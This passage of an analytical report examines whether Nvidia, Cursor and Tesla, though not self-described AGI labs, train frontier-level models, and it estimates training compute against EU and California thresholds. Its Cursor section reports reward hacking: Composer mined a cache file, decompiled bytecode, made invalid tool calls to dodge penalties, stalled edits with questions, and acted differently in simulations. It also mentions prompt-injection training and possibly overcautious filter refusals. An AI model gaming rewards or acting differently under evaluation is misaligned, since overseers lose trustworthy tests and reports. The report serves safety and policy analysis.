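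Staff score each hazard again after adding safeguards. In the policy's sample entry, the risk of disinformation falls from 49 to 5 once Nvidia blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark. (The formula can't produce 49, and the nearest possible score is 48, so the figures are presumably illustrative.) The service that runs the model applies the first two safeguards, so someone who downloads the weights can run them without either. For an open model, the original score is therefore more accurate.

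### A definition that leaves out followers

Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Taken literally, this definition covers only a model that is more capable than every existing one.

Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale. The best model in the world scores 100 and Nvidia's scores 95, so Nvidia's is not a frontier model. A year later the best scores 200 and Nvidia's scores 190. Nvidia's still isn't a frontier model, though it is almost twice as capable as the previous year's leader. If models become dangerous at 120, Nvidia has built a dangerous model that its definition never covered. A company that stays slightly behind can keep building more capable models indefinitely without the definition applying to them. The EU's AI Act avoids this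 problem by covering models that *match or exceed* the most advanced ones.

Several of Nvidia's promises depend on whether a model counts as "frontier". The company says it will stress-test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia will at first let only essential staff access the weights. It will also limit customers' freedom to fine-tune the model without safeguards on Nvidia's own service. Simkin and colleagues list four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

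However, the policy also treats level 5 as the level for frontier models, and a model can reach level 5 without outperforming every other developer's models. Nvidia's staff could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which part of the policy they used. The scoring table is much more useful for a company that follows the leading developers.

Nvidia also needs tests that would reveal an unexpected ability. Simkin and colleagues suggest adapting ARC, a set of school science questions, to detect whether a model can do more than its developers intended. But *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on the model, shows that the base model answers 97% of ARC's harder questions correctly and that the four competing base models score between 95% and 97%. ARC can't show that one large model has become unusually capable if they all get nearly perfect scores.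 WMDP, another benchmark Simkin and colleagues mention, is more useful because it tests for hazardous knowledge.

### Two-thirds of the way to the European threshold

Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, and Nvidia pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (5.5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fifteenth of California's, but far above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

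Nvidia might have come closer to the systemic-risk threshold if training had gone more smoothly. The run became unstable twice, after about 8 trillion and 16 trillion tokens. Engineers traced the first failure to a step in which they had reduced numerical precision to save time, but they never found the cause of the second. They returned to a copy of the model saved at about 15 trillion tokens, began winding down training early and cut the total to 20 trillion, which Nvidia calls a practical decision. They had also tried a schedule that ended at 25 trillion tokens, which would have used 8.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would have reached the threshold at about 30 trillion.

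The estimate leaves out everything after pre-training. Nvidia used about 70 billion tokens for the main round of supervised fine-tuning, which took less than half a percent as much compute as pre-training. Reinforcement learning compute is harder to estimate, because the model generates long attempts at each task before learning from them. Post-training would have to use about half as much compute as pre-training to push the total over 10²⁵ FLOP.

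The figure also excludes the compute other developers used to train models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which Nvidia used to write worked solutions for Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data. The Commission's exemption for distillation leaves the same compute out of the legal count.

If Nvidia doubled both the active parameters and the tokens, training compute would quadruple to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well over the European threshold but only about a quarter of California's.

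Nvidia had trained a model above the European threshold before. Nemotron-4 340B, which came out in June 2024 and is not part of the new Nemotron 4 family, used all 340 billion of its parameters for every token. Nvidia trained it on about 9 trillion tokens, using roughly 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This was before the European duties took effect and more than a year before Simkin and colleagues wrote that the company had no frontier models in development. Nemotron 3 Ultra is almost certainly the stronger model, although it used little more than a third as much compute.

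### What the model can do

Nvidia's model card gives these scores, among others, for the full-precision version.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in open-source software | 71.9% |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Multi-step work on a computer's command line | 56.4% |
| IOI 2025 | Problems from a programming olympiad | 570 out of 600 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 87.0% |
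| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Very difficult academic questions | 26.7% |
| CritPt, without tools | Research-level physics | 3.1% |

In its headline comparison, Nvidia judges the model to be about as accurate as three Chinese open models, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen-3.5. Those three score between 69.5% and 73.8% on SWE-Bench Verified. Nvidia claims that its model is much faster at the same quality. By Nvidia's own account, then, the model is a strong follower and would not meet the company's definition of a frontier model.

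Much of the model's skill as an agent came from post-training. It scored 14.3% on BrowseComp after the main round of supervised fine-tuning and 44.4% by the end of post-training. On GDPVal, a benchmark of professional tasks such as preparing reports and spreadsheets, its score rose from 23.2 to 46.7.

Nvidia did this in two main steps. It first used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It then trained more than ten specialised teacher models for fields such as software engineering, search and office work. The main model attempted tasks from each field, and the relevant teacher scored its attempts token by token. This transferred some abilities much better than others. The main model closed 88% of the gap to its teacher on SWE-Bench Verified, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam. Nvidia thinks the method works best when the main model can already produce roughly the right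 kind of answer and needs to learn which steps to prefer.

Some of the results surprised the engineers. On an earlier version of Terminal Bench, the main model scored 54.0%, while the teacher model for that field scored 50.0%. The main model did particularly well on data science, and Nvidia suspects that training on office work had helped. Another team gave the science teacher a round of reinforcement learning on subjects such as humanities and sociology, and the teacher improved in every field.

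These surprises were harmless and welcome, but they show on a small scale how a company can train a model for one purpose and find that it has become better at another. Nvidia noticed because it had a benchmark for the second ability. It would have been much less likely to notice an improvement in an ability it never measured, such as planning how to synthesize a toxin.

### Safety training and safety tests

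The model card gives no results from dangerous-capability evaluations and refers readers to separate subcards for safety, bias and privacy. The technical report describes a good deal of safety training. Nvidia fine-tuned the model on about 45,000 English examples of how to respond to sensitive requests, then added about 15,000 translated examples in each of six other languages. It also trained a teacher model to resist hidden instructions. In a typical exercise, a user asks the model to read a document that contains instructions to leak data or change a record. The model passes if it finishes the user's task without following those instructions.

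This should make the model safer in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how much the model could help an attacker who had removed the safeguards. That matters more for open models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them to stop refusing. Nvidia's data also included a lot of chemistry, some of it derived from ChEMBL and ZINC, two databases of molecules that drug researchers use. The good commercial reasons to teach a model chemistry are also reasons to test what it can do with that chemistry before release.

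Nvidia is preparing a broader set of tests called Model Risk Bench, which it announced together with Nemotron 4. Hintze's *KI-Agenten auf Speed* gives mid-December as the release date. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), Model Risk Bench combines shared definitions of risks, methods for measuring them and post-training techniques for reducing them. With these, a company can find a model's weak points, train it further and test it again.

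Model Risk Bench grew out of work by Nvidia and Microsoft, which published a white paper in October for businesses that use open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) introduced the paper on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. IT之家 lists Hugging Face, Cisco, Scale AI and the research organisation MITRE among the benchmark's other contributors, and says it covers risks such as cybersecurity, bias and data protection. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance also contributed. Nvidia launched that group in July to build open defences for AI agents, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*.

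Among the partners, Cisco provided models and tools that check code, detect tool calls, protect personal information and trace where a model came from. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, is working with Nvidia to develop monitors that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, describes how the company trained Nemotron models to be safer in four of the risk areas that Nvidia and Microsoft had defined. It gives the example of a defence analyst who asks a model to summarise public reports of an accident at a chemical plant, and then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark tests how models handle requests like the second.

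Model Risk Bench is the part of Nvidia's safety work that comes closest to testing for severe harm, but it is mainly meant for businesses choosing and deploying models. A bank, for example, wants to know whether a model will leak its customers' data or obey a malicious email, whereas Nvidia needs to know, before publishing the weights, whether the model could help a stranger cause a disaster. Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench six months after releasing Nemotron 3 Ultra. If a customer discovers a dangerous ability after a model's release, the customer can choose another model, but Nvidia can't recall the copies already downloaded.

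### Models that write code for chips

A model can also raise frontier risks by speeding up AI research, even if no criminal uses it. Nvidia is unusually well placed to build such a model because it designs the hardware and much of the software that other developers depend on.

This software includes kernels, short programs that tell a GPU how to do a particular calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Training a model involves running the same kernels over and over, so a faster kernel lets a developer do more training on the same chips. Programmers usually write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, and few people can write good ones.

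Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on about 100,000 examples of CUDA work. To make them, it took problems from software libraries and had other models write several kernels for each. It then compiled the kernels, checked their numerical results, timed them and kept the fastest correct one for each problem. It added examples from an in-house CUDA agent, each pairing a faulty or slow kernel with a repaired or faster version. Because a computer can check a kernel's correctness and speed, the work is well suited to reinforcement learning, and models may improve at it quickly.

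Nvidia also used about 1.2 million examples of code that describes a chip's circuits. In some, the model had to turn a written specification into a design. For others, Nvidia removed a feature from a working design or inserted a realistic error, and the model had to restore the design. Better chip design would take longer to affect AI than better kernels, because a company has to verify and manufacture a chip before anyone can train models on it.

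While training Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's engineers found that some work was running on badly placed processors, according to the technical report. Grouping the GPUs correctly raised the overall speed of reinforcement learning by 20%, and keeping each process close to its GPU raised it by another 10%. If the two gains multiply, the same machines did almost a third more work. The report doesn't attribute these fixes to a model, but an agent that could find many improvements of this size would be as useful as a lot of extra hardware.

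None of this shows that Nemotron 3 Ultra is good enough to speed up research noticeably. A hundred thousand examples is a small part of its training. Nvidia's model card mentions KernelBench, a test of kernel writing, among the evaluation software, but the results table has no score for it.

Nvidia's policy gives staff little reason to check whether the company has become an AGI developer. Simkin and colleagues list four frontier hazards, and neither faster AI research nor loss of human control is among them. They write mainly about products, so it is unclear whether the in-house CUDA agent would be scored at all. If it were, it could score 3 or 4 for autonomy, but it would score only 2 for its ability to write text, even if that text were code that made the next model cheaper to train.

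### Why Nvidia trains models

In December Nvidia presented its new models as a way to strengthen American leadership in technology. Kari Briski, who leads its open models, said open models let developers build freely with their own data and adapt the technology to their needs. IT之家 reported that companies can train the models further while keeping that data on their own machines.

Nvidia also has an interest in models that run well on its chips. It trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in NVFP4, a compact number format that needs less memory and computing time, and called the run the largest demonstration yet of stable and accurate training in that format. It compared the model's speed with that of rival models on its own GB200 hardware. A customer who adopts Nemotron has a good reason to buy the chips it was built for, and Nvidia can give the weights away because it earns its money elsewhere.

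None of these reasons requires an ambition to build AGI, so Nvidia is at least a partial counterexample to the view that only companies with that ambition come near the frontier. Nvidia knew it was training a large general model and said so in its marketing. But it may have missed that the model could require the precautions in Nvidia's own policy, because "frontier" has a much narrower meaning in the policy than in the company's announcements.

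Because Nvidia sells chips, it also has a reason to supply models to every industry that might buy chips. On the day it announced Nemotron 4, Nvidia also announced models for robots, industrial vehicles, biology and business predictions. It also announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a small model that sorts requests, chooses the right tool and decides whether to pass a task to a larger model or a person. This is close to the coordinating service that Drexler imagined in 2019. Nvidia's policy covers complete systems that Nvidia builds, but customers can assemble these parts into a system themselves.

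## Cursor: a software company that retrains other companies' models

Anysphere, usually called Cursor after its code editor, took another company's model and trained it much further, whereas Nvidia trained its model from scratch. For most of its history, Cursor gave programmers a convenient way to use models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and itself trained only small models that completed a line of code as the programmer typed. On 29 October 2025 it released Composer 1, a model for longer programming tasks. The title of the announcement, which Willison (2025) links to, described Composer 1 as "a fast frontier model".

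Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explained the reasons in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He compared a model to a storage drive with limited space. A general model uses much of that space for things a programmer never needs, so a company that fills the space with programming can get equally good code from a smaller, cheaper model. He said Cursor did not necessarily care even about programming in general, only about "software engineering inside Cursor and inside Cursor only", although Composer 2 has a trillion parameters.

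### Where the abilities come from

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. Cursor considered GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as base models, all of them Chinese and open-weight. Kimi answered 83.2% of Cursor's questions about software libraries correctly, the most of the three. DeepSeek did better on the other two tests, but Cursor chose Kimi for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored the candidates' scores as agents because those abilities "can drastically change during the RL [reinforcement learning] stage". For the same reason, a safety test of the base model is weak evidence of how safe the finished model is.

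Cursor then trained Kimi on a large amount of text, mostly code, at what Cassano called "almost sort of pre-training scale". In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted each programming problem several times in a simulated Cursor session with the same tools that customers' agents use. Training strengthened whatever the better attempts had in common.

When Cursor trained its model with reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best score across many attempts both rose. If the training had only taught the model to choose more reliably among answers it could already give, the best score would have stayed about the same. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems, so the base model's abilities apparently did not limit what the trained model could do.

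| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

These percentages come from Chan and colleagues, who ran most of the tests with Cursor's own software. CursorBench consists of real tasks from Cursor's engineers, so it favours a model trained for that setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi, which would leave almost no improvement. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more convincing, because even Moonshot's figure for Kimi is only 50.8.

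Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on the same Kimi checkpoint. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from working software, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. Cursor also began correcting individual mistakes within long sessions. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, records how the model's probabilities change, and trains the model to match those probabilities without the reminder. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

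Customers supply feedback as well as tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from live sessions, infers from users' reactions which responses were good, and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. It checks each version for lost programming ability before release. That check would not catch a gain in some other ability, and a company that tests for dangerous capabilities once per named model would leave the versions in between untested.

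### A quarter of the compute

On 20 March 2026 Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, wrote that only about a quarter "of the compute spent on the final model", Composer 2, "came from the base" (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's. The European Commission starts to treat a modifier as a provider when the modification uses one-third of the base model's training compute, so Cursor would have exceeded that threshold about ninefold.

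Whether Composer 2 also passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's line for systemic risk, depends on how much Moonshot had used. Digital Applied gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 further. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a chart Cursor released for Composer 2.5 shows that Kimi K2 accounts for 7.5% of the compute, the K2.5 stage for another 7.5% and Cursor's training for 85%. If the two Moonshot stages used equal compute, K2.5 took about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including K2's training.

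| | Base | Cursor's training | Total | Cursor's training compared with the one-third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 9 times |
| Composer 2.5 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 17 times |

On these figures, Kimi K2.5 was below the European threshold and both Composer models were well above it. Moonshot would not have had to notify the Commission on grounds of compute, but Cursor would have had to because of the training it added. Both Composer models were below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

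The estimate for Composer 2 is rough and seems oddly high. Cursor's 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train the model on about 94 trillion tokens, six times as many as Moonshot used for K2. Part of the gap arises because very long sessions take more computation per token than the formula allows for. The model also has to generate its attempts in reinforcement learning, which Cassano thinks should take about a third as many processors as the training itself. But Robinson may have been counting processor time or money instead of operations. If so, the true number of operations could be lower, because processors often sit partly idle during reinforcement learning, or higher, because Cursor's chips were recent and fast.

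Cursor had enough hardware to perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Cassano said it had tens of thousands of GPUs, and the hypothetical carmaker's 20,000 processors could perform that many operations in 26 days.

Cursor very probably trained enough to count as a provider, and Composer 2 probably passed the systemic-risk threshold. Both conclusions hold even if the estimate of Cursor's training compute is much too high. Composer 2 would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP only if Cursor's own training had used less than 4 × 10²⁴, under a quarter of the estimate. Cursor would fall short of the one-third rule only if it had used less than 2 × 10²⁴, a ninth of the estimate. If by "the base" Robinson meant only the original K2 run, the total drops to 1.2 × 10²⁵, only slightly above the systemic-risk threshold.

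### Is a coding model general?

All this matters under the European rules only if Composer is a general-purpose model, and Cursor could argue that it isn't. Cursor trained Composer for one job, and the Commission exempts models that can do only one thing competently.

The argument looks weak, because the exemption depends on what a model can do, and software engineering includes many kinds of tasks. Chan and colleagues mention that people also use Composer 2 to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs. Composer 2 began as a general model, and Cassano said the further training included web pages and "world knowledge". Some of Kimi's other abilities may have weakened during the training on code, but Cursor has published no test that would show how many.

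Even if Composer were good only at software engineering, it could pose a frontier risk, because much of the work in a cyberattack is ordinary software engineering. Attackers read unfamiliar code, run commands and try again after a failure, and Cursor was training Composer to do the same.

### Faults that Cursor noticed

Neither the Composer 2 report nor the Composer 2.5 announcement gives any results from dangerous-capability evaluations. Chan and colleagues ran sensible product tests of the model's programming skill, how it handled ambiguous requests and interruptions, whether it followed instructions, and whether it edited code when it should only have answered a question.

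When Cursor tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the tasks. They refused three when Cursor tested GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor scored the refusals as zero. The filters may have been overcautious, but a company looking for signs of risk would have asked what those tasks were and whether its own model had completed them.

Cursor was much more open about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. While rebuilding deleted features, Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. Another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found both cases with monitoring agents and presented them as faults in the training tasks. They are also evidence of the model's ability, because people who search software for security holes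 use the same techniques.

Live training produced subtler faults. Jackson and colleagues had been discarding sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded session brought no penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

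Cassano also said the model could sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaved differently in the simulation. This would complicate any safety test Cursor might run, because such tests usually take place in simulations too.

### Who could have known

Cursor was in the best position to notice. It knew its own compute, and Robinson's remark shows that somebody there had compared it with Moonshot's. Anyone with that ratio and the Commission's guidelines could have done the calculation above in a few minutes. Cursor may have done so privately, but its technical report doesn't discuss the European rules.

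Moonshot knew what it had put into Kimi, but could not test Cursor's retrained version before the release. Afterwards, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi as part of an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, handled part of the reinforcement learning, so it knew a good deal about the scale of the work, but it had no evident reason to ask about European thresholds.

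Cursor left Kimi out of the launch announcement, so customers did not know which base model they were using. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users with spotting the references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's staff. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and the company named Kimi when it launched Composer 2.5. Without that embarrassment, Robinson might never have published the figure of a quarter, and a regulator would have had little information unless Cursor had notified it.

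### How common the practice is

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It found that companies already use these models widely, but that much of the use is "hard to track". The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and described them as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It therefore provides good examples but no estimate of how many companies use the models.

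Airbnb told the investigators that an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so a regulator could not find such users by tracing payments to the developers.

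The chairmen were mainly worried about dependence on China, so they wanted to know where the models came from. That is a separate question from how much a company had added to a model and what the result could do. Adapting a model to summarise support calls normally takes a tiny fraction of its original compute, so Airbnb and DoorDash are probably far below the one-third level. Many companies have started with another company's model, as Cursor did, but very few are likely to have retrained one as extensively.

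### From Cursor to Grok Build

Cursor soon moved beyond one narrow task. In the Composer 2 interview, Cassano hoped that later versions would no longer need another company's base model. By May, Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the SpaceX division that makes the Grok models. Cursor said the new model would use ten times as much total compute. If the comparison was with Composer 2.5, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times California's threshold.

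In June Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained on more than 100,000 GPUs and meant for general use, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026). The model was probably Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July, less than four months after Composer 2. Cursor called Grok 4.5 "the first we've built for more than software engineering", as quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

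SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August, in a share deal that valued the company at $60 billion. At the end of November it renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports that a small team used the editor's own agents to rewrite its agent window in weeks instead of the expected months, and that the new version can run hundreds of agents at once.

The people who made Composer now work for SpaceX, which openly develops frontier models and can hardly overlook laws written for companies that do. But the change did not immediately bring more disclosure about safety. Forkast noted that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without a model card, whereas OpenAI had published a detailed account of how GPT-5.6 sometimes overstepped its instructions.

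## Tesla: driving software turned into an agent that uses computers

SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, is also building an agent with the carmaker Tesla. Elon Musk runs both companies. Tesla has spent years training neural networks to turn camera video into steering and braking for its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, and into movements for its humanoid robot, Optimus. In 2026 it applied the same approach to a computer screen. Tesla is the closest real counterpart to the invented carmaker, except that much of its agent's general knowledge comes from another company's language model.

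Musk announced the project on 11 March 2026 as Digital Optimus, or Macrohard, a play on Microsoft. According to Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026), Grok, the language model from SpaceX's subsidiary xAI, does the planning. A network built by Tesla processes the last five seconds of screen video and keyboard and mouse actions, then chooses the next action. Musk said Tesla's network would run on AI4, the $650 computer in Tesla's cars, and Grok on Nvidia hardware in the cloud. He also said the system could in principle "emulate the function of entire companies".

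The long-term plan is an agent that can operate any software a person can. It could do office work while running on the computers of parked cars or on dedicated units at Tesla's charging stations, as 瓦砾村夫 explains in *马斯克：特斯拉AI在AI4芯片上可以打到暗黑破坏神折磨II了* (2026).

### From steering wheel to mouse

A driving network and a computer-using network can learn the same kind of function:

next action = f(recent video, recent actions, goal)

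A driving network receives video from cameras and a route to follow, and it outputs steering, acceleration and braking. A network that uses a computer receives video of the screen and a goal, which might be to finish a quest or fill in a form, and it outputs mouse movements, clicks and key presses. Engineers can train either network by imitation, which means recording what a person saw and did and adjusting the weights to make the person's actions more probable. Reinforcement learning can then improve on the human examples, and it suits games well because games already have a score.

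Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the agent uses the same technology as FSD and Optimus. That could mean that Tesla started from weights trained on driving, or only that it reused the network design, training software and chips. The second is more plausible because a screen, unlike a road, can change completely from one frame to the next when somebody presses a key, and small text matters much more on it. Driving footage also contains no key presses, so Tesla must have needed new data. AI Spectrum India noted after the announcement that neither company had released technical documentation, so outsiders could not tell how much of the driving system Tesla had kept.

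Tesla's experience helps most with speed. Most computer-using agents take a screenshot, process it and then act. If each cycle takes three seconds, the agent sees the screen 20 times a minute, which is enough to book a flight but too slow for a fast game. A network that runs 30 times a second sees the screen 1,800 times a minute and has about 33 milliseconds to choose each action. Carmakers have had to solve this problem because a car has to react immediately when a child runs into the road.

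The fast network remembers only five seconds, or 150 frames at 30 frames a second. That is enough to notice an enemy charging but not to remember why the character entered the dungeon. Grok keeps track of the goal and can draw on what it learned from text, such as which combination of skills suits a character or what an accounting program is for. In September 2024 Musk said xAI's models were too large for the computers in Tesla's cars. The two-part design avoids this problem by running Grok in a data centre, where it can take longer over its decisions.

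### What Musk claimed and what viewers saw

Musk described the agent's progress in short posts during the autumn. BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk* covers the October claims, for which he shared no video or scores. The live demonstration followed on 1 December and lasted three hours, according to *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer* (Imperatrice, 2026).

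| Date in 2026 | Ability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October | Gets about halfway through the Diablo campaign; is good at Counter-Strike; is learning League of Legends | Musk's word |
| 20 November | Plays Diablo at Torment II, one of the hardest settings, on the AI4 car computer | Musk's word |
| 1 December | Plays Diablo IV at the much easier Hard setting, in a group with three people | A live stream, with a display of key presses and mouse positions |

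The agent in the stream was called Groktimus. According to *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026), the agent's level-41 character fought monsters beside the human players, completed a quest objective and went back to town for the reward. The agent reportedly received only the pixels on the screen, with no access to the game's memory or internal interfaces. Musk had warned two days earlier that he was using an early test version and that the stream might be embarrassing.

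Some viewers doubted that a model was playing the game. The display of key presses proved that inputs were reaching the game, but not whether they came from a model, a script or a person. Viewers on a Korean forum thought they saw a human briefly take over. A Korean newspaper report, 함's *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개* (2026), also mentions calls for technical verification.

The stream probably showed a real agent, since Tesla clearly has the skills to build one and the two companies had little to gain from faking a moderately difficult game. But it didn't confirm the November claim. The character was playing on Hard, perhaps because a new game season had begun that day, so viewers didn't see the agent play at Torment II. They also couldn't tell whether the fast network was running on a car's computer or on something much larger. A better test would let outsiders choose an unfamiliar game or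 office program, watch the machine and keep the logs.

Even if all the claims are true, they are mainly evidence of quick perception and control. Someone can be very good at Diablo and know nothing about computer security. The project's direction matters more than the game. BriefTea mentions a Tesla job advert for work on agents that browse the web and use professional applications. An agent that did those things well would be useful in far more jobs than a driving system.

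### What Tesla calls itself

A week before announcing Digital Optimus, Musk predicted that Tesla would be one of the companies to build AGI, and probably the first to build it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form", meaning Optimus, as quoted by Ekpotu (2026) in *Elon Musk*. Musk usually uses "AGI" to mean technology smarter than the smartest human, according to Molla in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*. That is a higher bar than most definitions set.

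The company's formal language is more restrained. In its results for 2025, Tesla said it was continuing to change from "a hardware-centric business to a physical AI company", as quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla energy storage deployments jumped in ‘crucial AI transformation year’* (2026). "Physical AI" normally means AI that controls machines, such as cars and robots, so the term doesn't cover an agent that works in a spreadsheet.

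Basenor's *Musk Recruits for AGI at Tesla & xAI* describes a similar division in Musk's recruiting, with "real-world AGI" at Tesla and "digital-world AGI" at xAI. Digital Optimus crosses that boundary, because Tesla's engineers are now building half of a digital agent. By December the AI teams at both companies had adopted the name "Super Intelligence".

Tesla's chief executive has announced that AGI is its business, so the company doesn't need to discover this, but he has made similar announcements before. According to Electrek (2026), he claimed in 2023 that Tesla had worked out "some aspects of AGI", predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, and later moved the date to 2026. An engineer at Tesla could reasonably treat the March post as more of the same, so another announcement from Musk would not help staff to tell if the company really did come close to AGI.

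A lawsuit can also give a company reasons to describe its AI as narrow or broad, regardless of what its models can do. In June 2024 a pension fund sued Musk on behalf of Tesla's shareholders, arguing that by founding xAI he had diverted staff, chips and attention from Tesla. That September, Musk wrote that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI". Electrek argues that keeping the two companies' work separate on paper helped his defence, and that Digital Optimus destroyed that defence.

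Electrek also objects that Tesla isn't making AGI at all. If the agent can't work without Grok, the intelligence belongs to xAI, and Tesla is only xAI's customer. This is fair about where the knowledge comes from, but it understates Tesla's contribution. A language model that can operate a program quickly enough is more capable in practice than one that can't. A combined system can also be general even if none of its parts is, as Drexler argued about collections of services.

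### What road-safety tests measure

Carmakers are used to testing dangerous products, and companies that work on autonomous driving do some of the most careful safety testing in AI. Their usual measure is the number of crashes per million miles, which they compare with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. For rare events this takes an enormous amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, it can claim with 95% confidence to be at least as safe as people once:

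n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Basenor puts the distance driven with FSD at more than 8.4 billion miles by March 2026, about thirty times that figure. But the calculation assumes that the software drives alone, and most FSD customers have to supervise it, so the record shows how safe the car and its driver are together. Robotaxis without a driver provide cleaner evidence of the software's safety. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reports that Tesla was offering robotaxi rides in eight cities in Texas and Florida by December 2026.

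Regulators collect some of this evidence themselves. In 2021 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A carmaker's staff therefore know to report a qualifying crash, whether or not they think their software was at fault. No comparable event prompts them to report that a driving network has learned to use a web browser.

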